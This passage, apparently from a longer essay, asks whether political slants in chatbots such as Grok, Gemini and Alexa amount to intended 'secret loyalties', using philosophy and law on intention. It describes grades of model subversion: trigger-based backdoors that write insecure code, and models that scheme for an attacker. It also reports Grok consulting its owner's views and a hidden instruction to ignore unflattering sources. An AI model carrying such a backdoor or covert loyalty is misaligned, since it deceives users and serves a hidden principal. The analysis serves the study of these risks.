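*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by starting its classification with the attacker. The paper is about secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise an AI system. It uses "subversion" for attacks that embed malicious behaviour in a model so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests, and distinguishes three grades of subversion.

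The mildest threat is systematic ideological bias, which an attacker could plant by tampering with training data, for example to make a model favour the Chinese Communist Party. Basic backdoors are more serious. They make a model misbehave when it meets a trigger, for instance by writing insecure code when it recognises an American government project. The most serious are "sophisticated secret loyalties", in which a model schemes on the attacker's behalf across many situations without a trigger.

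Banerjee and Aarne use "secret loyalty" much more narrowly than Kwon and colleagues, whose definition includes a model that performs one fixed favour for its principal in response to one trigger. Banerjee and Aarne would call that a basic backdoor. They thought existing models were not yet capable of sophisticated secret loyalties, so by their standard neither Gemini nor the early Grok models could have had one.

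Their mildest grade doesn't require loyalty to an actor's wider interests. A biased model might repeat one side's position on certain subjects and never look for other ways to help whoever planted the bias. But their own example shows how easily the categories overlap. The Chinese Communist Party is an organisation that governs a state, so it could certainly be a principal. If its agents secretly trained a foreign model to praise it, the model would meet all four earlier conditions.

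Banerjee and Aarne rank ideological bias as the least concerning grade because it is relatively easy to detect, though they acknowledge it could still do considerable harm. They argue that an evaluator can find it by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive subjects. That is convincing for a model that praises the same party at every opportunity, but less so for subtler slants, such as the one ChatGPT's memory feature produced. Banerjee and Aarne also accept that people disagree about what counts as neutral and that it is difficult to trace a bias to particular training examples. An evaluator might therefore establish that a model leans one way without learning whether anyone made it do so on purpose.

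Gemini doesn't fit this scheme, because Google was changing its own product and no attacker was involved. But developers and attackers are harder to tell apart when the suspect is an insider. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. They note that news networks and social media companies already enforce ideological alignment through editorial and moderation policies, and that human organisations already blur the distinction between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty". A chatbot that favours its company's owner could be an example of either.

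### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard documented this first. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), when he asked Grok about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views. Journalists at TechCrunch got similar results on other controversial subjects.

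In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes reproducing the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Its reasoning log, which users could open, showed that it had searched X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". Grok then answered "Israel".

Willison found no instruction in Grok's system prompt that explained why it looked up Musk's views. Grok readily repeated the prompt, which told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question and did not mention Musk. Willison suggested that Grok knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked up Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion. He thought there was a good chance that xAI had not intended this.

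According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), by 13 July xAI had added a comment to the prompt saying that forming preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". In the same comment, xAI promised to fix the underlying model. In a statement two days later, quoted by Fortune (2025), xAI explained that when a user asks Grok what it thinks, it reasons that an AI has no opinions of its own, then looks up statements by Musk or xAI so that its answer will match the company's position. A new line in the prompt told Grok that its answers should come from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

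An accused company's account of its own motives needs independent support, and xAI's has some. Grok's behaviour was more erratic than a planted loyalty would probably be. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Users could also read Grok's searches in a log, and someone who wanted it to spread Musk's opinions in secret would have had good reason to hide those searches.

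The missing instruction is weaker evidence. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) notes that xAI's published prompts were incomplete. The company had blamed an earlier run of antisemitic posts partly on a line that did not appear in the published history. Training could also have produced the behaviour without any instruction. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering* (2025) describes Musk's deliberate efforts to make Grok challenge what he considers "woke" orthodoxy. If xAI had rewarded answers that Musk would like, Grok might have learned to look up his views to produce them. xAI would then have intended a political outcome, with deference to Musk as a by-product. No published evidence shows that this happened, but at the time xAI had not published the kind of document in which developers usually describe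 a model's training.

Grok 4 also illustrates the difference between adopting someone's opinions and advancing his interests. It seems to have treated Musk as an authority on what its own opinion should be. Musk might well gain if a popular chatbot repeated his views, but the searches embarrassed his company, so a model weighing his interests would have had reason to avoid them. The behaviour's activation was fairly broad, since it appeared on several political subjects, though not, according to The Decoder, when someone asked about the best type of mango. Its action was narrow, because Grok only looked up Musk's views and sometimes followed them.

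If xAI's account is accurate, Grok 4's behaviour centred on a specific person but no one intended this, so it does not meet the version of the definition that requires intent. It comes much closer to meeting the abstract's version. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model, clearly Grok 4, that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. They cite it alongside loyalties that researchers deliberately planted in test models.

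### The instruction about Musk and Trump

An earlier episode at xAI left written evidence of intent. In February 2025, days after the release of Grok 3, users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that Grok had been calling Musk, its owner, the biggest spreader of misinformation, and had listed Trump first when a user asked who deserved the death penalty.

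*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's response. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction existed and said an employee had added it, thinking it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. He wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point." He also called the change "obviously not in line with our values".

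This case is much closer to a loyalty than Gemini or Grok 4 is. Someone wrote the sentence on purpose, and it named two people and kept unflattering sources about them out of Grok's answers. The definition requires only that someone intentionally caused the behaviour, so it can still be a loyalty if, as Babuschkin explained, a single employee was responsible. The principal also doesn't need to have asked for help or even known about it, so Musk could be the principal even if the employee acted without his involvement.

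It is less certain what the employee meant by "help". They may have wanted to protect Musk and Trump, or they may only have wanted to stop Grok from giving one notorious answer and chosen a crude way to do it. The wording makes the second explanation harder to believe, because a rule against weak evidence would not need to name anyone. xAI has not identified the employee or published the records of the change, so Babuschkin's account rests on his word. One person could plausibly have made the edit alone, but that would also mean xAI's review process missed a politically explosive instruction.

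The loyalty, if it was one, was to Trump and Musk rather than to the Republican Party, since the instruction did not protect other Republicans. It still had an obvious partisan side, because Trump was the Republican president, Musk was working for his administration, and no Democrat got the same protection. It was also very narrow, because it applied to one kind of claim and required one fixed action.

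Whether it was secret is harder to decide. Babuschkin argued that xAI deliberately left its prompts open so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. The Decoder pointed out that the same prompt told Grok never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep the text out of ordinary answers. Users found the sentence quickly, so it was badly hidden if xAI or its employee meant to hide it. But being able to extract a prompt is not the same as being told what it says, and someone who only asked Grok about misinformation would have received an answer with no warning that Grok had been told to ignore some sources.

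In April 2025 Grok's answer to the question about misinformation changed again. The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk or Trump and instead said that the biggest spreader was difficult to identify. The answer stayed the same when the question was rephrased, which the publication took as a sign of intentional modification. That suspicion is reasonable, but an update meant to make Grok more cautious about ranking people could have had the same result. The new answer was easier to defend because it is difficult to measure who spreads the most misinformation on X. It protected the same two men as the February instruction had, but this time users could not point to a sentence that named them.

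## Intending a policy without intending its consequences

Even if the April 2025 change to Grok really was a general rule against ranking people, whoever approved it would have known that it spared Musk and Trump, since Grok had been naming them. But they could have expected and accepted that effect without adopting the rule for that purpose. Philosophers and courts have long drawn this distinction, mostly in cases about killing and discrimination, and it also applies to a developer whose policy helps one party.

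### Direct and oblique intention

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew the classic distinction between direct and oblique intention in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For Bentham, a consequence is directly intentional if the prospect of producing it was part of what led the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person thought it likely but the prospect of it played no part in leading them to act.

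His example is the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while out hunting. If Tyrrel aimed at a stag, knowing that he was just as likely to hit the king, the death was obliquely intentional. If he shot the king out of hatred, the death was directly intentional, and "ultimately" so, because he wanted nothing further from it. If he shot the king in order to rob the body, the death was still directly intentional, but only "mediately", as a step towards the plunder. Similarly, a developer might slant a chatbot towards a candidate because he wants her to win, or because he hopes she will reward him with a government contract. The developer intends the slant directly in both cases, even if he doesn't care who governs in the second.

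Bentham called oblique consequences intentional in a weaker sense. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a later chapter on the legal concept of intention, calls them foreseen side effects and reserves "intended" for effects the agent acts to bring about. Under its test, an action has at least partly failed if an intended effect doesn't happen, whereas a side effect makes no difference to whether the action succeeded. The chapter allows that an agent might want a side effect, so being pleased about a partisan slant is not enough to make it intended.

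### Double effect and the two bombers

The doctrine of double effect, a rule in Catholic moral philosophy that goes back at least to Thomas Aquinas, is based on this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it can permit someone to cause a death as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but prohibits killing an innocent person as a means to that end. *Double Effect*, on the website The Information Philosopher, lists four conditions: the end must be justified, the means must be justified, the agent must not intend the harm, and the good must be proportionate to the harm.

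A developer who shows that a partisan effect was only a side effect has therefore met just one of the four conditions. A misinformation filter that caught very few false stories but wrongly flagged thousands of one party's supporters would fail the proportionality condition, even if its purpose was innocent.

It can be hard to tell a means from a side effect when the agent is certain that both will happen. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) approached the problem by treating intentions as parts of plans. Desires can conflict harmlessly, so someone can want to play basketball and finish a paper today even if he knows there isn't time for both. But he can't rationally intend both, because intentions have to fit together into a plan he believes he can carry out.

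Bratman later applied this view to two imaginary pilots, in a passage that The Information Philosopher quotes. Terror Bomber attacks a school because killing the children will frighten the enemy into giving up. Strategic Bomber attacks a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children. He won't give any other order that might cause the enemy to evacuate them, and if they move, he will change his target. Strategic Bomber does none of this, and his raid is just as successful if the children are away that day.

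The same tests apply to the developer of a misinformation filter that flags one party's supporters more often because they share more false stories. Suppose the other party's supporters start sharing just as many, and the gap disappears. A developer who wanted accuracy has no reason to respond, but one who wanted the gap will look for another rule that restores it.

In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci objects that the example doesn't say enough about what the pilots believe. If they agree about what each raid would achieve, it is unclear why Terror Bomber chooses the school, and he may seem worse because that choice is unwarranted, not because of double effect. Comparing developers who adopt the same policy for different reasons avoids this problem, because they all make the same choice.

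### "Because of" and "in spite of"

American constitutional law takes its wording for the distinction from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, got the second-highest score on one exam but placed sixth on the list, behind five male veterans. She argued that the law discriminated against women because almost all veterans were men.

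A judge in the lower court had agreed with Feeney. He reasoned that the harm to women followed from the law as surely as heads must be down if tails is up, and asked how anyone could call such a consequence unintended. The Supreme Court accepted that the legislature must have foreseen the harm but ruled against her by seven votes to two. It held that a discriminatory purpose means that lawmakers chose or reaffirmed the policy at least in part "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its harm to a group. It found no evidence that Massachusetts had wanted to keep women out. Justice Stevens added that the law disadvantaged about 1.9 million men as well as 3 million women, which he took as evidence that it was not meant to favour men.

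The majority wrote in a footnote that when harm to a group is this predictable, a court can draw a strong inference that the lawmakers desired it. But it called this "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and found that the law's legitimate purpose and its history outweighed the inference in this case. A developer who had seen before launch that a filter would flag one party twice as often as the other would be in a similar position. People would have good reason to ask what he wanted, but his knowledge alone wouldn't settle whether he intended the disparity.

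Justice Marshall, dissenting, pointed out that a legislature can want both to help one group and to hold back another, since lawmakers often act for several reasons. Courts often cannot tell which reason was dominant. The majority's phrase "at least in part" allows for mixed motives, but the Court found none in this case.

### Knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal law divides states of mind more finely. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, uses four grades, and a developer with a slanted chatbot could fall under any of them:

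- **Purpose:** he wants the slant, as a goal or as a means.
- **Knowledge:** he is practically certain that the policy will cause it.
- **Recklessness:** he knows that there is a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it and goes ahead anyway.
- **Negligence:** he doesn't notice the risk, but should have.

On Amazon's account, leaving Harris off Alexa's list looks like negligence. If Solana's sources were right that Google's team had been warned about "overdiversification", Google may have been reckless about producing absurd pictures. That would not make it reckless about helping a party, which is a separate effect that the warning may not have mentioned. (These are analogies, since neither company faced a criminal charge over the episode.)

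The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to measure blame without considering intent. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), they start with how much a different action would have reduced the chance of the bad outcome, then discount this if the alternative would have cost more:

blameworthiness = reduction in probability × (N − extra cost) / N

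N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less a given cost reduces blame. Suppose that a chatbot launched without a political test has an 80% chance of a slant, that testing would cut this to 10%, and that testing costs 10 units where N is 100. Skipping the test raises the chance of a slant by 0.7, and the adjustment for cost is (100 − 10)/100, or 0.9, so the developer's blameworthiness for skipping it is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63.

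Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner may judge an agent by probabilities other than the ones he had in mind. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it endangers heart patients, they judge him by what he would have believed had he read it. Likewise, a developer can't escape blame because he never thought about politics.

### Three developers, one policy

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately, by asking what the agent would have done if the action had made no difference to the effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on their work and gives a simple first version of the definition. An agent intended an effect if some other action would have been just as good for him if it were guaranteed to produce that effect too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. He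 intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the insurer had been certain to pay anyway. But he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

Three hypothetical developers are considering the same policy for an image generator. All three foresee that it will make the people in the pictures more diverse, and make the pictures somewhat less accurate and slanted towards one party. They differ only in how much they value each effect. Adopting the policy is worth 4 to each developer and doing nothing is worth 0, so all three adopt it, and their decisions look identical to an outsider.

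| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Accuracy cost | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Slant | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **Adopting the policy** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
| Doing nothing, slant guaranteed | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Doing nothing, diversity guaranteed | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Doing nothing, both guaranteed | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the slant were guaranteed anyway, B would do nothing, because doing nothing would get him 5 instead of 4. A and C would still adopt the policy. So by the simple test, only B intended the slant.

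That is clearly right for A, who gets nothing from the slant, but the result for C is odd. C would also adopt the policy if diversity were guaranteed, since 3 is less than 4. The simple test therefore implies that C intended neither the slant nor the diversity, even though they are the only things he likes about the policy and he accepted a loss of accuracy to get them.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this problem in another example. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and he values their deaths equally. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. The simple test therefore implies that he intends to kill neither of them.

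Their solution is to look for the smallest set of effects that, if guaranteed together, would remove the agent's reason to act. For C, that set contains both diversity and slant. Together they are worth 6 to him without the policy, which is more than 4, and neither is enough alone. C therefore intended both. Ward and colleagues reach the same result with their second version, which also requires the smallest set. Without that requirement, irrelevant effects would count as intended. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, and she is also signed up for the charity's newsletter. Adding the newsletter to the set changes nothing, so she didn't intend to get it. The slant is left out of A's set for the same reason.

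This refined definition doesn't count every welcome effect as intended. If a fourth developer valued diversity at 5 and the slant at 1, he would do nothing if diversity were guaranteed, so the slant would only be a side effect he liked. When the two effects are worth 4 in total and the lost accuracy is worth 2, the slant counts as intended if it is worth more than 2, because it could then have justified the policy by itself. B values diversity at only 1, so he doesn't intend it. If he told the public that he had adopted the policy for the sake of diversity, this would be a pretext, even though he does like diversity a little.

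Older accounts also cover C. Bentham called a consequence "inexclusively" intentional when the prospect of something else also motivated the act. The Supreme Court's phrase "at least in part" would include C too, provided the slant was one of his reasons.

That proviso points to a weakness in the formal definitions, which derive C's intentions from his values. Two developers could have exactly C's numbers, but one might have counted on the slant when deciding, while the other decided for the sake of diversity alone and was glad to hear about the slant afterwards. Bratman rejects the idea that intentions reduce to desires and beliefs, and his view seems better here, because only the first developer made the slant part of his plan. The definitions are most reliable for an agent who adds up everything he cares about before acting, which few companies do.

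A later decision can distinguish C from A more clearly. Suppose an engineer offers a version of the policy that keeps the diversity and removes the slant at no extra cost. A has no objection, but C keeps the old version because the repaired one is worth only 1 to him. He would have no reason to refuse the repair if the slant were guaranteed either way, so even the simple test now shows that he intends to keep the slant. The Supreme Court's wording also covers this situation, since a decision-maker can "reaffirm" a policy because of its effects after adopting it for other reasons.

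#### Where the definitions disagree

The two papers treat uncertain results differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that an agent intends to bring about only the best outcome he thought possible. A developer who hoped to shift answers ten points towards his party, but managed only two, would not have intended the smaller shift. Ward and colleagues object that this can exclude outcomes that were clearly the agent's reason for acting, and can include outcomes he had no power over. They consider the agent's reasons in each possible situation, so the smaller shift can count as intended. They also require that the agent believed he could affect the outcome, so a developer who had no idea that his policy could influence politics would not have intended its political effects.

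The result also depends on how finely the model divides up the effects. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case in which someone pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will stop only because it hits a man. If the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person who pulled the lever intended the collision but not the death. If it treats them as one event, the person intended the death too.

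A developer could exploit the same ambiguity. The employee who told Grok to ignore sources naming Musk and Trump might say that he intended only to remove those sources, not to protect the two men. That defense would be unconvincing here, because removing unflattering sources about someone is a way of protecting him.

Ward and colleagues also apply their definition to AI models, by changing a situation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. When a user asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it answered the question about aspirin, which suggests that its aim had been to get the user help. The method can mislead, however. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive but refused once the user claimed to know them already. The claim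 probably made the request look more suspicious, but a naive reading would be that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. Even a sound result would show only the model's aim, which might differ from what its developer intended.

### Serving someone and wanting an outcome

So far the question has been whether a developer intended a slant. A secret loyalty also requires an intention to serve a specific principal, and a developer can have either intention without the other:

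| | Intends a partisan outcome | Does not intend a partisan outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Intends to serve a principal** | An engineer secretly trains a chatbot to help his party win elections | A company trains a chatbot to please its owner, whose opinions happen to favour one party |
| **Does not intend to serve a principal** | An employee quietly tunes a chatbot to argue for gun control because he believes in it | Amazon leaves Harris off Alexa's list of refusals |

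One way to test whether the company in the second example intends an effect is to ask whether it would still train the chatbot the same way if that effect were guaranteed anyway. If the owner were certain to be pleased whatever the chatbot said, the company would have no reason to train it that way. But it would still do so if the slant were certain to appear anyway and the owner still needed pleasing. The company's aim is therefore the owner's approval. The benefit to his party is a side effect, which would go to the other party if he changed sides.

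The employee who believes in gun control, by contrast, would stop if the laws he wants were certain to pass. A guaranteed victory for the party that supports them would not satisfy him if its leaders did nothing about guns.

Outsiders could easily confuse these two cases, because a chatbot might repeat its owner's politics whether the company wanted to please him or to promote those views.

The engineer who works for his party has both intentions, and they are connected because he uses the slant to serve the party. Serving the party can also be a means to something else. Someone who cares only about gun control might decide that the surest way to get it is to elect one party, and build a chatbot that helps that party on every subject. He intends the party's victory only as a means, which Bentham calls "mediately" intentional, but he still intends to serve the party and so belongs in the same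 cell as the engineer.

The table puts Alexa in the same cell as developers who behaved differently. Amazon says it overlooked Harris, whereas developer A knew about the slant and accepted it. Neither intended a partisan outcome or meant to serve a principal, but A may deserve more blame because it knew. The table also leaves out secrecy. A party's official campaign chatbot belongs in the top left cell, but its loyalty is not secret if the party's name is on it.

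### Why harmful side effects seem intentional

Most people don't use the word "intentionally" as these definitions would suggest. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published an experiment with 78 people he had approached in a Manhattan park. Some read about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

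Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. In both stories his attitude was the same, and the environmental effect was a foreseen side effect by every definition above.

The difference, now called the Knobe effect, has held up well. Many Labs 2, a large replication project that reported in 2018, repeated the experiment with thousands of people in many countries and again found a very large difference. Other researchers have found it in Hindi speakers and preschool children. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some think moral judgement is part of the ordinary idea of acting intentionally. Others think people say "intentionally" because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman. The wording of the question also matters,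 since fewer people agree when researchers ask whether harming the environment was the chairman's intention.

Bratman had already argued that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, who knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. The player tries for both anyway, to improve his chances, and hits one. He hits it intentionally, but he didn't intend to hit it. If he had, he would also have intended to hit the other, since he was trying equally hard for both, and it would be irrational to intend two things he knew he couldn't achieve together. Bratman concluded that a concern with responsibility can affect which actions people call intentional without changing what the agent intended.

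No experiment described here tested the Knobe effect on AI systems and political parties, but the effect suggests how an argument over a slanted chatbot might go. Supporters of the party it hurts would tend to say the company slanted it intentionally, while supporters of the other party would see an accident, even if both agreed on what the company knew and wanted. If Solana is right that Google's team was not much troubled by the absence of white people in Gemini's pictures, some of the team resembled Knobe's chairman. People who felt insulted by the pictures would then naturally call the result deliberate, even if nobody at Google had set out to produce it.

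## Cases between accident and design

Google adopted Gemini's diversity policy on purpose, and critics can argue from that fact that the slant was deliberate too, without any leaked memo about elections. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Google adopted the policy deliberately.
2. The policy put a contested value into practice, namely that pictures should show a range of people even when the user hasn't asked for one.
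3. That value belongs to one side of American politics.
4. So Google deliberately gave Gemini a partisan slant.

Google has admitted that it chose the policy. It is also fair to call the value contested. Few people object to an image tool that works for users worldwide, but Google could have pursued that goal in other ways, such as asking users whom they wanted to see. The value is clearly associated with Democrats, who have mostly defended diversity programmes, while Republicans have campaigned against them. "Belongs to one side" is still too strong, since some Republicans like diverse pictures and some Democrats don't care.

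The conclusion doesn't follow, however, because people can intend a policy without intending all of its effects. A Catholic hospital that refuses to perform abortions has a deliberate policy based on a contested value, and its managers know which party agrees with them, but they needn't be trying to help that party. The Church opposed abortion long before the parties divided over it, and the hospital would presumably keep its rule if the parties swapped sides. Likewise, no one has shown that Google would have dropped its diversity policy if Republicans had come to support it.

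Critics can repair the argument by dropping the claim about helping a party. The hospital does intend for fewer abortions to take place, which is what one side of the dispute wants. Similarly, if Google varied the people in its pictures to make users see society in a certain way, the ideological outcome was its aim, not a side effect. Google would then have a political aim but no principal, like the employee who tunes a chatbot to argue for gun control.

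This version depends on why Google wanted varied pictures. Raghavan gave a commercial reason, that users around the world would probably want them. Critics pointed to the politics of the people involved. Fortune (2024) reported that they accused Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, of a history of politically charged views, and that Elon Musk called him a big part of why Google's AI was "so racist and sexist". After the 2026 midterms, Vice President Vance said in a speech, quoted in an opinion piece in The New Republic, that the creators of virtually every powerful model, with the possible exception of Musk, were "extremely progressive in their politics" and would embed their worldview in every answer. The writer of the piece replied that there was no evidence of companies secretly doing this.

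An employee's opinions are weak evidence about a policy that OpenAI and Meta also adopted in some form. The lectures on stereotypes that users reported are better evidence, because a company that only wanted to please a worldwide market had little to gain from scolding its customers. Some ideological aim therefore seems plausible, but it would extend only to the range of people shown in ordinary pictures. Raghavan wrote that Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group", and no one has produced evidence that it did want this. Sergey Brin went further, saying that Google was still not sure why its model "leans left in many cases" and that the lean was not intentional (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'*).

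### What Google knew before launch

A developer can also be at fault for a slant it never wanted if it knew of the risk or could easily have found out. In Gemini's case, there is little public evidence of what Google knew or could easily have found out, and most of it concerns a different risk. The Associated Press noted that Google researchers had warned in a 2022 technical paper on the Imagen image model that such tools raised concerns about social and cultural exclusion.

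*Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (Android Authority, 2025) summarises a WIRED report in which former employees described the testing of Gemini's image tool. Testers found that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. They asked for more time to fix such problems and urged the product team to block pictures of people altogether. These warnings were about offensive stereotypes, which the diversity policy was meant to prevent. Android Authority suggests that Google then overcorrected. Only Solana's anonymous sources describe a warning about "overdiversification", and no published record shows anyone telling Google that the pictures would favour a party.

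Some reports also suggest that Google rushed. WIRED reported that Google shortened its usual months-long safety review for Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, and overruled people who wanted to delay the launch. Google replied that no team with a say in approving launches had recommended against it. Benzinga's *Google's push to hurry up was the culprit behind Gemini's image mess* gives a similar explanation for the image tool's problems, but only secondhand.

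The historical errors would have been easy to find, since users found them by asking for images of popes and Vikings. In early March, less than two weeks after the pause, Brin said Gemini was "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. If Google could assemble those tests in days, it could have run them before launch.

A developer who fails to run an easy test is careless, but he didn't intend the result unless he skipped the test because he hoped for the slant and preferred not to know. A more ordinary explanation is one-sided testing. If testers look only for pictures that demean minorities, every correction pushes the system in the same direction, and they have no way to see when they have gone too far. The system can end up with a slant that nobody chose. Republicans could fairly answer that a company's choice of tests shows whose complaints it worries about. That would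 be a political bias in Google's attention, and a real fault, but it wouldn't mean that Google wanted Gemini to refuse to draw white people.

### Keeping a policy after finding the slant

Once users have published examples of a slant, a developer who keeps the policy does so knowingly. This is good evidence of a partisan aim only if the developer could have removed the slant with little sacrifice, as in the case of developer C, who turned down a repair with no drawbacks.

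The speed of a repair is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the repair was:

| Case | What happened | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, September 2024 | Amazon added a refusal for Harris | Within two hours of the video |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unprompted answers about "white genocide" stopped | Within a few hours |
| Gemini, February 2024 | Google paused pictures of people | About two days after the first complaints |
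| Grok, July 2025 | xAI removed an instruction allowing "politically incorrect" answers, then restored it | Removed after about two days, restored a week later |

Amazon only had to write one fixed answer, and Google could switch off a feature, but a quick repair doesn't necessarily convince critics. In the summer of 2018, Trump accused Twitter of hiding prominent Republicans. The New Republic reported that by the end of July the company had fixed a bug that kept about 600,000 accounts out of its search suggestions. A Republican congressman still raised the bug at a hearing in September, and Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, conceded that its effect on the parties "was not impartial".

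The July 2025 case is more informative because xAI brought the instruction back. By 6 July the company had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and apologised. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that on 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed such answers.

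xAI surely didn't want Grok to praise Hitler. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts, so even a short instruction can have effects that its author never planned. But when xAI restored the wording, it had already seen the worst of those effects. It must have valued something about the instruction enough to risk a repeat. The likeliest candidate is that Grok sounded less "woke", which Musk had been demanding in public. In the Supreme Court's terms, xAI reaffirmed the instruction in spite of the Hitler posts and probably because of its effect on Grok's politics.

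A lean acquired in training is harder to remove than a line in a prompt. For the 2026 midterms, the research studio Convovo asked two models through their developer interfaces to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers. In a sample of 30 races with web search off, the model picked 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. Asking for a single name exaggerates the lean, because a slight but consistent preference produces the same answer nearly every time.

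OpenAI objected that ordinary ChatGPT users would not see these results, since the consumer app declines to tell people how to vote. This is a reasonable objection to the headline figure. It also means that the refusals hide the lean without removing it, and Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who led the study, said simple prompts could get around them. Leaving the lean in place doesn't show that OpenAI wants it, because nobody outside the company knows what trade-offs removing it would involve. The suspicion that it does would be much stronger if OpenAI had an easy and effective correction and chose not to use it.

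### Neutral rules chosen for their side effects

In the cases so far, the developer adopted the policy for some other reason, and the slant was a side effect. A developer who uses a pretext chooses the slant first and then looks for a respectable rule that will produce it.

Suppose a manager wants a chatbot to favour the Democrats. She considers three rules: ignore websites that fact-checkers rate poorly, decline questions about crime statistics, or require two sources for any claim about a politician. She tests how much each would help the party, picks the one that helps most and announces it as a safety measure. The rule is not party-blind, even though its wording mentions no party, because she chose it to help one.

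A North Carolina voting law shows what evidence of this can look like. Before passing it, legislators asked for data on how people of different races used various voting practices, such as early voting. They then restricted several practices that Black voters used disproportionately. In 2016 a federal appeals court struck down the law's main provisions, finding that they targeted Black voters with "almost surgical precision". The court thought the legislators might have wanted to help Republicans, since most Black voters supported Democrats, but held that targeting voters by race was unlawful even for partisan ends.

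An AI developer can't avoid suspicion by refusing to measure political effects. Measuring them reveals little about intent, because a careful developer would also do it to keep them small. The rule the developer chooses after seeing the results is more revealing. Suppose two filters catch the same amount of misinformation and cost the same, but one affects Republicans twice as much as the other does. A developer who knows this and picks the filter with the larger effect on Republicans needs to justify that choice, however the rule is worded.

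Someone may choose a rule that helps their side because they sincerely think it is the best one, and people often find their own side's rules the most reasonable. This is bias rather than pretext, because the stated reason is the real one.

### When an employee and the company want different things

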